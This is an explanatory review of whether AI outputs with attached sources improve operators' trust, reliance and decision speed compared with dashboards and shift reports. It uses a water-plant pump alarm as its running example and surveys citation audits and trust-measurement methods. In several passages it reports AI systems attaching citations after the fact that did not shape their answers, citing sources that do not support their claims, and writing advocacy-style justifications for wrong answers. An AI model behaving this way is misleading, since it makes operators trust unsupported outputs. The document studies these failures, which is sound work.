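# Do AI outputs with attached evidence improve operators' trust and decision speed compared with dashboards and static reports?

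## Three ways of giving an operator information, and the evidence an AI output can carry

An operator is someone whose job requires acting on incoming information, such as an air traffic controller, a hospital clinician, an intelligence analyst or a technician at a water plant. Operators have long received that information through dashboards and written reports, and artificial intelligence (AI) can now provide it too. Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language, can turn logs, documents and sensor data into an alert or a recommendation. Many of these systems attach their sources, and they usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and the model writes its answer from the results.

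The argument for attaching sources to an AI output is that people can check an answer when they can see its basis. On this view, operators will trust the output about as much as it deserves and decide faster than they would with a dashboard or a static report. This combines claims about trust, reliance and speed. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is what people do with the output. The argument also depends on the attached material supporting the output, which it often doesn't.

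### One alarm in three formats

In a hypothetical case, a vibration alarm sounds at 02:40 for pump 3 at a water treatment plant, where one technician is on duty. The pump sends treated water into the town's mains.

A dashboard is a continuously updated display of selected measures, which the operator has to interpret. The technician's dashboard shows live curves for vibration, bearing temperature, flow, motor current and suction pressure (the pressure at the pump's inlet). Vibration has climbed for forty minutes and the bearing is 9 °C warmer than at midnight, but the dashboard doesn't show why. A worn bearing would produce these curves, but so could cavitation, which happens when inlet pressure drops so far that vapour bubbles form in the water and collapse inside the pump, shaking it.

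The evening supervisor finished the one-page shift report at 22:00. It mentions slightly raised vibration on pump 3 since Tuesday and an inspection due on Thursday. This is a static report, a document prepared before the decision that does not change while the operator uses it.

The AI alert reads, "Pump 3 has a failing bearing. Start pump 4 and stop pump 3 within 30 minutes." It links to the vibration record, the temperature record and a maintenance entry from March. This alert is an evidence-linked output, which means an AI answer, alert or recommendation together with the material that the system presents as support for it. The two records and the maintenance entry are the attached evidence.

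| | Dashboard | Shift report | AI alert with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| How current is it? | Seconds old | Ends at 22:00 | As recent as the records the system read |
| Who selected the information? | The engineers who designed the screen | The evening supervisor | The AI system, for this alarm |
| Does it recommend an action? | No | Only Thursday's inspection | Yes: start pump 4, stop pump 3 |
| Can the technician inspect the basis? | Yes, the readings themselves | Only by finding the supervisor or the logs | Yes, as far as the links go |

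The formats differ in all four respects, so comparing them cannot by itself show which difference mattered. Suppose technicians with the AI alert stop the pump two minutes sooner than technicians with the dashboard. The links may have helped, but the recommendation alone could have saved the time, even if no technician opened a link. To isolate the effect of the evidence, an experimenter has to compare the alert with the same alert without the links.

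Product names are a poor guide to a tool's format. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, built a test interface to resemble a news dashboard, but it counts as an evidence-linked output because it displayed an AI system's verdict on a claim with a certainty percentage and two source documents. Deep research agents, AI systems that run many web searches and write up the results with citations, produce evidence-linked outputs that become static reports once somebody files them and consults them a week later.

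### What an output can carry

The simplest attachment is a link to a whole document, such as the pump manufacturer's manual. The technician can check that the document exists, who issued it and when, and with enough reading can find any passage that qualifies the claim. Checking that it exists is worthwhile because some citations are invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reported that 3–13% of the web addresses in AI citations were fabricated. However, reading a whole document takes time. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a test of how well LLMs support clinical statements with quotations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that time-pressed clinicians cannot verify answers efficiently from links to broad texts.

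A retrieved passage reduces how much an operator has to read. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, retrieved three paragraphs from a science news article for each fact that an AI system had extracted from it. They used BM25, a standard formula that ranks paragraphs by the words they share with a query. A reader can compare the wording of the answer with the wording of the source in a few seconds. But the query included the AI's own answer, so the formula returned the three paragraphs that most resembled that answer, whether it was right or wrong. A passage also cannot show that the rest of the document contains no exception.

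An even finer link connects a phrase to a particular span of the source. In the pump alert, the words "bearing 9 °C warmer" would open the stretch of the temperature record that shows the rise. The technician can then check each part of a sentence and notice which parts have no linked evidence. The 30-minute deadline, for example, might have no link.

An explanation is text or graphics that a system produces to justify or account for its output. The alert might include a note that vibration and temperature rising together are typical of bearing wear. The technician can judge whether this argument is coherent and fits their experience with pumps, but has to check its facts elsewhere. Explanation differs from evidence mainly because the AI system produces it, so a fault that corrupted the recommendation can corrupt the explanation too. The temperature record would contain the same numbers even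 if the system had never issued an alert.

Some systems show their reasoning by displaying the goal, the options they compared and the result they project, which researchers call automation transparency. The technician might learn from this display that the system assumed pump 4 was available when it was actually dismantled in the workshop. It is harder to establish whether the computation followed the displayed steps. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) reviews research finding that language models differ widely in how much they depend on the reasoning they write out, and that some produce it only after reaching an answer.

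A confidence score is the least informative evidence an AI output can carry. Warren and colleagues' fact-checking interface calculated its percentage from the probabilities the model gave to the words "True" and "False" as its verdict. The closer those probabilities were to each other, the lower the certainty. Such a score can help an operator decide how carefully to check an output, provided that outputs marked 80%, for example, are right about 80% of the time, but it doesn't show what to check. People also interpret the score in incompatible ways. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer,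 so the user didn't need to.

### Genuine sources that do not support the claim

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times report reprinted by the Miami Herald in 2026, describes one that said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to three real pages: a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. It still counts as an evidence-linked output, because the definition requires only that the system present the material as support. A definition that also required the material to support the claim would be useless in a control room, since nobody could tell whether an alert met it without first checking the evidence.

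Researchers have measured how often such failures occur since the first AI search engines. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found that on average 74.5% of citations supported the statement they accompanied, with a range of 63.6% to 89.5% between engines. Those figures describe an early generation of engines, and the current ones vary even more.

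Three audits from 2026 checked whether the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews support what the overviews say. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected overviews for trending searches in March and April, split them into 98,020 single claims and used an LLM to compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, contradicted or disagreed about 4.1%, and did not address 7.0%. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) puts support at 67% for answers to difficult factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September. Its classifier found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than human coders, and correcting for that raised the estimate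 to 56.7% (range 45.3% to 68.6%). Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

Differences in the questions probably explain much of the spread. Sport made up just over half of the trending searches, and Agnoli and colleagues describe those searches as much simpler than their own health questions. In their sample, support fell from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex. The checking also differed. Xu and colleagues did not read cited social media pages, and estimate that in the most generous case those pages could halve the unsupported share, to about 5.3%. Oumi, the start-up behind the 67% figure, used a checking model that it develops itself. Google told the newspaper that the Oumi study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect real searches. Errors in the answer key would distort Oumi's accuracy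 figure but matter much less for support, which depends on comparing a sentence with the page it cites. Answers to unusual questions may well be harder to source, though.

Support rates are also lower when whole answers are counted instead of individual claims, because one unsupported claim means the answer is not fully supported. In the audit of trending searches, 89.0% of claims passed, but only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. In Webb's data, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a study by Wu and colleagues (2025), which found that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven LLMs lacked full support from their cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked full support.

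Research agents, which write longer documents from more sources, do worse. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave research questions to 14 models and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts. For the strongest commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the factual check. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, while the links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. An operator who opens a link and glances at the heading will therefore usually see the right subject but learn little about whether the claim holds.

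Exact quotations solve only part of the problem, because a genuine quotation may not support the whole claim. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best models reached 72% to 78% full support. Most claims that fell short were partly supported. In one answer, the model recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation covered only the dose and the purpose, not the week. When the researchers had another model search the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Claude Opus 5 had usually read the evidence it needed but had not quoted enough of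 it. The pump alert could fail in the same way if it included a temperature record that supported the diagnosis but no evidence for the 30 minutes.

Partial support is also the most common result in biomedical research questions. Of 4,649 real citations that *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. With a different AI judge, the wrong-paper share was 10.6%, so these figures depend partly on which judge is used.

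The evidence so far suggests that answers with good citations are not more often right. In the health audit, the share of supported statements had no relation to accuracy and completeness, judged against physician-written criteria (a correlation of 0.01), and overviews with no sources scored about as well as overviews with them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant link between how often six chatbots cited sources and how often they answered news questions correctly, though six is a small sample. In Oumi's test, the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91% between October 2025 and February 2026, as Google moved from one version of its Gemini model to the next, but the share of correct answers without full support from their links also rose, from 37% to 56%.

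All these audits used web pages, research papers or clinical guidelines. None tested links to sensor records, and Onweller and colleagues note that their work does not cover systems that cite an organisation's internal documents. The percentages give a plant reason to test its own system, but they are a poor predictor of the results.

### Old quotations, missing records and explanations written afterwards

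A quotation can be genuine and fully support a claim but still mislead because the facts have changed. Suppose the pump alert quotes a vibration limit from the 2019 manual, but the plant has since installed a pump with a different limit. The quotation would pass every check described so far. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own measure, since a fully supported claim may rest on an outdated source. An answer can also be more out of date than the evidence shown with it. The Miami Herald reports that a Toronto data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a newspaper headline about it.

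Live sources create the opposite problem. In the audit of trending searches, the cited pages appeared to support only 48.23% of claims about weather and climate. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to delay. Forecast pages update constantly, and the researchers often captured them hours or days after Google had written the overview, so a temperature that was right at the time looked unsupported. A link from an alert to a live sensor feed has the same problem. A technician who wants to check the alert and then act on it needs both a stored snapshot of what the system read and the live record of the present state, with times on each.

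Omission is harder to detect because every link on the screen can be sound. In the pump 3 example, if suction pressure fell just as vibration rose, that would point to a blocked inlet and cavitation. Switching to pump 4 would not help if it draws from the same inlet. An alert that links only to vibration and temperature would cite two true and relevant records but still lead the technician to the wrong action.

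*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in AI research agents. The researchers score each document in a fixed pool on a question from −1 to +1, according to which side it supports and how strongly. The pool's verdict is the average score of all N documents, (Y₁ + … + Y_N)/N. An agent reads only some of them, and what it reads early affects what it searches for next and when it stops, so the average score of the documents it reads can differ from the pool's. For 200 medical review questions, the researchers kept the pool constant and changed only the order, placing supporting studies first in one run and opposing studies first in another. This moved the average score of the documents read by about 0.24 on the scale from −1 to +1.

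Their remedy predicts a score for every document in the pool, including the unread ones, and corrects the predictions using the documents the agent read. It gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to pick or to reach before stopping. On the medical questions, this cut the sensitivity to order by 39.4%, but brought the estimate only 9.2% closer to the true average of the pool. The method needs a known pool and a log of the agent's choices, which a reader of an ordinary web answer does not have. A water plant, however, has a complete list of the sensors on pump 3, so an alert could show all of them and mark the ones the system used.

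The remaining hard case is an explanation written after the answer. Irons and colleagues deliberately produced such explanations for their experiment. They gave a language model an article and an existing answer, right or wrong, and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". For some wrong answers the model argued against the answer anyway, and the researchers kept those texts. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Most of the explanations they received were closer to advocacy than to a check, and the text itself would not necessarily have revealed the difference.

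A model can also add a citation after producing the statement it is meant to support. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the system also retrieved that document and the document causally influenced the statement. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital can produce "Berlin" from its training alone and then attach a retrieved page that happens to agree, or even a page about Berlin's nightlife that merely contains the word. They call this post-rationalization, and in their experiment it accounted for up to 57% of citations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in later work on a model's internals, similarly found that the decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

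Whether the system consulted the evidence before or after settling on its advice may not matter much for a single decision. If the temperature record shows a bearing about to fail, that is a good reason to stop the pump either way. The order matters more for what the technician concludes about the system. If the system reacts to the alarm code and looks for matching records afterwards, ten alerts with correct links are little evidence of how it will perform when the alarm code is wrong, even though they look like proof that it reads the sensors well.

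## How studies measure trust, reliance and decision speed

After receiving ten alerts with correct links, a technician will have an opinion of the alert system. But trust and reliance don't always match. A technician who doubts the system may still follow its advice because three other alarms are sounding.

### More trust is not always better

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust in it, and trust shapes the intention to use it. That intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. Operators who trust an automatic controller may still not use it because they have no time to switch it on or because they trust their own judgement more.

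Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation when that isn't warranted, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that works. For AI outputs, the equivalents are overreliance (accepting a wrong output) and underreliance (rejecting a right one). Lee and See give examples of both. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. More trust might have helped the mills, but the ship's crew already trusted the automation too much, so Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

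An operator whose trust is right on average can still rely on a system badly. Suppose the pump alerts are right 90% of the time about bearing faults and 50% of the time about blocked inlets, and both faults are equally common. A technician who expects any alert to be right 70% of the time has the correct average, but is too sceptical about bearings and too trusting about inlets. The technician's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because it doesn't vary with the part of the system or the situation. Links to evidence could improve specificity without changing average trust, so a study that reported only the average would miss the benefit.

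Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) notes that the strength of the relationship varies widely. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. Only one deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. In that experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), reliance fell less than trust ratings did. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024), Schmitt and colleagues coined the term "trust reliance paradox" after finding large differences between stated trust and behaviour among people answering comprehension questions with a chatbot's help.

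Reliance is also an imperfect measure of trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that two people can both decide to rely on a system even though only one of them considers it trustworthy. A study of evidence-linked outputs therefore needs to measure both trust and reliance.

### Questionnaires for trust and workload

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found 30 kinds of trust measure in the literature. The most common was a custom scale, written by the researchers themselves and often just a single question about how much the participant trusted the system. A single question is quick enough to repeat many times during a task, but results from different custom questions are hard to compare.

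The most widely used published questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues introduced in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers reverse the scores of the unfavourable statements and average all twelve. Because the scale takes a while to complete, researchers usually give it only at the end of a block of trials, so participants have to remember how they felt.

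In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the scale on 540 Americans recruited online, who read short descriptions of AI applications. Those who read that an assistant had found them a good phone plan gave it an average trust score of 5.03, compared with 3.38 among those who read that it had found them a bad one. The researchers then cut the scale to three statements, about being confident in the assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two further studies, scores on the short version distinguished good assistants from bad ones and predicted whether people intended to follow the advice. However, participants only read about the applications, and the researchers measured their intentions, not their behaviour. Kohn and colleagues also report criticisms that the full scale is biased towards positive answers and less sensitive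 than other scales.

None of these scores shows whether trust is deserved. To assess that, a researcher can ask operators what percentage of the outputs they think are right and compare their answers with the true percentage. Kohn and colleagues caution against using such an estimate as the only measure of trust, because it covers perceived competence and little else. It still has an advantage for comparing displays, because it can be checked against a correct answer.

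The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines* (2026), which evaluated infusion pumps with critical care nurses, used a version that scores each item from 0 to 100. The performance item runs from good to poor, so a higher score is worse on every item.

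In the original method, people also compare the six items in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item becomes its weight. Suppose a controller rates time pressure at 90 and everything else at 30, and chooses time pressure in all five of its pairs. The weighted score is 90 × 5/15 + 30 × 10/15 = 50, while the plain average of the six ratings is 40. The plain average has become more common because it is quicker, but *An examination of the interrelationships among NASA-TLX dimensions utilizing the DEMATEL method* (2025) argues that it is appropriate only when the six items matter about equally. During an urgent alarm, for example, they clearly do not. Despite the questionnaire's popularity, HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a George Mason University catalogue of questionnaires,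 rates it at only 38% against a checklist for good scale development.

Operators may report a low workload because the display's links make checking quick, or because they have stopped checking. Only their decisions when the AI's output is wrong can show which explanation is right.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of AI outputs that people accept. This measure is crude because it includes cases where people agree with the AI without depending on it, such as when a technician would have stopped a pump even without an alert. Some researchers therefore ask people for a decision before showing them the AI's advice, and count only the cases where the two differ. Even then, the share accepted doesn't show whether people accepted the right outputs.

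Researchers need to know which AI outputs were right to calculate three rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of right outputs that people accept. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong outputs that they reject, which equals 1 − F.

In an invented example, an AI system produces 100 outputs, 70 right and 30 wrong. One group of operators sees them in display A and another in display B.

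| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 70 | 63 | 69 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 30 | 9 | 15 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 84 | 84 |
| Hit rate H | 0.90 | 0.986 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| False acceptance rate F | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Users reach 84% accuracy with either display. With display B, they accept six more wrong outputs but also six more right ones, and the two effects cancel out.

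Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people tell signals from noise, separates the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones from the general tendency to accept. It assumes that every output gives the operator an impression of how believable it is. Right outputs seem more believable on average, but the impressions vary, and the two bell curves overlap. The operator accepts anything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves. Bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them:

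d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. The point is measured from the centre in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. Half the area lies below the centre, so z(0.5) = 0. Ninety per cent lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so z(0.9) = 1.28. Shares under one half give negative values, such as z(0.3) = −0.52.

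For display A, d′ = 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.81 from unrounded values, and c is about −0.38. For display B, z(0.986) is about 2.19 and z(0.5) is 0, so d′ is about 2.19 and c about −1.09. A negative c means a tendency to accept. Display B's users are better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but their much greater readiness to accept hides this. If they raised their threshold until they accepted only 9 wrong outputs, as display A's users do, the model predicts they would still accept about 67 of the right ones, against 63 with display A. Training or a stricter procedure might therefore be a better remedy than going back to display A.

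But that conclusion depends on very few decisions. If display B's users had rejected one more of the 70 correct outputs, its d′ would have been 1.90 instead of 2.19, and if they had accepted all 70, the formula would have given infinity. Researchers who report d′ should also report the counts.

Neither accuracy nor d′ takes account of how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Display A then causes 9 × 10 + 7 = 97 units of harm and display B causes 15 × 10 + 1 = 151, so A is better. If rejecting a right output is instead ten times as harmful, perhaps because the output is a flood warning, A causes 79 units and B only 25. Under the first weighting, an operator who ignored the system and rejected all 100 outputs would reject 70 right ones and cause 70 units of harm, less than with either display. A study that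 compares displays without a condition in which people work unaided could miss this.

### Decision time and its relation to accuracy

Decision time is the time between the information appearing and the operator making a choice. It excludes the time needed to produce the information or carry out the choice. Kohn and colleagues explain that researchers also use decision time to infer trust, reading a quick decision about an AI recommendation as a sign of trust and a slow one as a sign of doubt. When operators have to notice and react to an event that the automation should have handled, a slow response is instead taken as a sign of trust, because trusting operators are thought to pay less attention, though the evidence for this is mixed. A study that uses fast decisions as evidence of trust cannot also count them as a separate benefit of the display.

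People can nearly always decide faster by checking less and making more mistakes, which is called the speed–accuracy trade-off. If technicians with linked evidence take 40 seconds and err 10% of the time, while technicians with a dashboard take 60 seconds and err 5% of the time, the links may only have encouraged technicians to hurry. Dashboard users might make just as many errors if they also had to decide in 40 seconds. A gain in speed is convincing when accuracy stays the same or improves, measured separately for right and wrong outputs. When both speed and accuracy change, researchers can set several time limits and compare accuracy at each.

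Timing only the correct decisions stops careless answers from counting as fast ones, but it can create a difference in speed that doesn't exist. Suppose operators take 20 seconds on each of 80 easy cases and 90 seconds on each of 20 hard ones, whichever display they use. They get every easy case right, but they get 15 hard cases right with a dashboard and only 5 with an AI alert. Their correct decisions then average about 31 seconds with the dashboard and 24 seconds with the alert, because the alert's average includes fewer of the slow, hard cases.

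| | Dashboard | AI alert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Average time, all decisions | 34 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Average time, correct decisions only | 31 seconds | 24 seconds |

The alert appears to save seven seconds only because its users failed more of the slow cases, and the average excludes failed cases. Excluding cases in which operators ran out of time causes the same problem.

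### Preferences and proxy tasks

Asking people which display they prefer is much easier than planting errors and counting how many people catch them. Another easy method is a proxy task, in which participants answer questions about the system, usually by predicting what it will do, instead of making the decision it is meant to support. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the results of both methods with those from real decisions.

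In one study, American crowdworkers saw 24 photographs of meals and were asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained its answers with either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They trusted the AI that showed similar meals slightly more than the one that listed ingredients (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% said they would rather use it.

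A separate group of 102 people made the decision themselves, 65 of them with explanations, and their opinions were the opposite. Buçinca and colleagues report that this group trusted the AI more with ingredient lists than with photographs (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% preferred the lists. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists. When it was right, the rates were 78% and 81%, a difference small enough to be chance. Since the question had only two answers, the first pair of figures are correct rejection rates and the second pair are hit rates. Calculated from these averages, d′ is about 1.10 for the photographs and 0.83 for the lists, and c is −0.22 and −0.46, so the lists made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and readier to accept the AI's answer.

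When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, anyone could spot the error by comparing the meal with the four example photographs. Checking a list of ingredients takes more knowledge of food and, according to the proxy group, more mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people making real decisions avoided that effort and followed the recommendation. People doing a proxy task can't skip the explanation, because they have to study it to predict the answer.

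Asking people to think aloud can also change the result. When the researchers had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do this while making the same decisions, eight preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. Having to talk about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

People sometimes give the better display higher questionnaire ratings. In the same experiment, people who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more and were more accurate than people who saw only its recommendation. The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, but the participants were crowdworkers judging food in sessions of about ten minutes or less, not operators with something at stake. The experiment shows that people can give the worse display higher trust and preference ratings, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

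### What a fair comparison requires

To compare formats, researchers have to give every group the same underlying information. If an AI alert uses sensor readings up to 02:40 and the shift report ends at 22:00, the alert has nearly five more hours of data. Comparing them as they are would still show a plant manager whether the alert works better than the current report. To find out whether the format itself matters, researchers need a report that also includes the readings up to 02:40.

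The recommendation and the evidence also need to vary separately. For the pump alarm, that means four versions:

| | No linked records | Linked records |
|---|---|---|
| **No recommendation** | Alarm only | Alarm and the three records |
| **Recommendation** | Alarm and "start pump 4, stop pump 3" | Alarm, recommendation and the three records |

Every technician should have access to the plant's ordinary readings, so that the links change only how easily they find the evidence. The bottom row compares the same alert with and without links, and the top row shows whether selecting the records helps even without AI advice.

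In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people answered 46% of the questions correctly without AI help, 68% with a recommendation, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. Researchers who compared only the first and last groups would have found a gain of 28 percentage points and might have credited it to the explanations, although 22 of those points came with the recommendation alone.

Researchers must also include AI errors deliberately, and more of them than most studies have room for. In the invented example, people rejected 21 of 30 wrong outputs with display A and 15 of 30 with display B, a difference of 20 percentage points. If each decision is independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 24 points, so chance could explain it. Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes about 177 wrong outputs per display. An AI system that errs 2% of the time would have to produce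 almost 9,000 outputs per display to reach that number, so experimenters plant errors instead of waiting for them. Frequent errors may make participants unusually suspicious, though, so some sessions should have few. The errors should also resemble real ones, for example a claim that is only partly supported by the genuine source it cites. Errors that are easy to catch by opening the link, such as an alert that cites the wrong pump, would make links look more useful than they are.

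The participants should be trained operators. Lee and See describe research by Riley (1996) in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students, who were more self-confident and tended to distrust automation. A study of students could therefore underestimate pilots' overreliance. Operators also need practice with every format in the comparison, because someone who has used one dashboard for ten years will be quick with it even if it is poorly designed. If each operator uses all the formats, the researchers should vary the order and use different cases of equal difficulty for each format.

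Finally, participants need a real deadline and other work to do. In research that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor automation caught almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many. Later experiments found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with rare faults. An unhurried technician with a single alert on the screen may open every link, but that is weak evidence of what someone working a night shift alone would do. Missing the deadline should have consequences, such as the failure of a simulated pump, and researchers should count a late decision as a failure even if it was the right one.

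## Whether visible sources raise trust, and whether that trust is deserved

The argument for showing sources has three premises: people notice them, sources make people trust the output more, and the extra trust goes to outputs that are right. If the third premise is false, sources could do harm by making wrong alerts more convincing. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public using chatbots and AI search, though one study tested airport security officers and intelligence analysts.

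### How often people look at the sources

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least monthly. Of the respondents, 94.7% said they checked its answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. The most common methods were searching online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common.

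The interviews suggest why people check less than they intend to. The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, valued sources as proof, and one said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". But another said they probably wouldn't open a link if they were in a rush, and several had come across links that were fake or didn't work. They liked designs that quoted the relevant excerpt, because an excerpt takes less effort to check.

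People check sources much less in experiments that record behaviour than the survey suggests. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people recruited online asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Citations appeared as small numbers, which showed the web address when the mouse hovered over them. Participants hovered over citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had them, and 58% of those who saw citations never hovered over any.

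In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, along with answers from a simulated chatbot. Half of the chatbot's answers came with links to three web pages. People opened at least one link for 22% to 28% of these answers, depending on the version. Most participants (189) never opened any, while 45 opened one every time. The researchers had asked them not to search the web, so the links were their only outside evidence.

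The presence of sources raises trust even among people who don't open them, but the content of the sources mostly doesn't. After Kim and colleagues' study, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against the chatbot when it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag".

### How much sources raise trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest test of references in AI search. In March and April 2024, 4,927 American adults each read nine answers from Google's AI search summaries, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another group of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

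References raised the trust score by 0.09 points. The main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as separate observations, which makes the result look more precise than it is. But Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the groups 500 times, and a difference this large appeared in only 3% of the reshuffles. The effect is probably real but very small. It was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics: inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. Explaining how AI search works did not raise trust on average, and highlighting statements by how certain they were lowered it by 0.16 points.

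People with references also spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but the difference shrank after the first three answers. An operator who receives dozens of alerts in a shift might lose interest in the links just as quickly.

Ding and colleagues found a larger effect. Participants rated their trust in answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five citations was small enough to be due to chance.

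### Trust before and after people learn the answer

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one, such as advice to start labetalol at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

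The chatbot's answer came in one of six designs. One had no indicator. Three showed the system's confidence as a label (high or low), the same label in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). The fifth showed source icons, and the sixth combined source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again.

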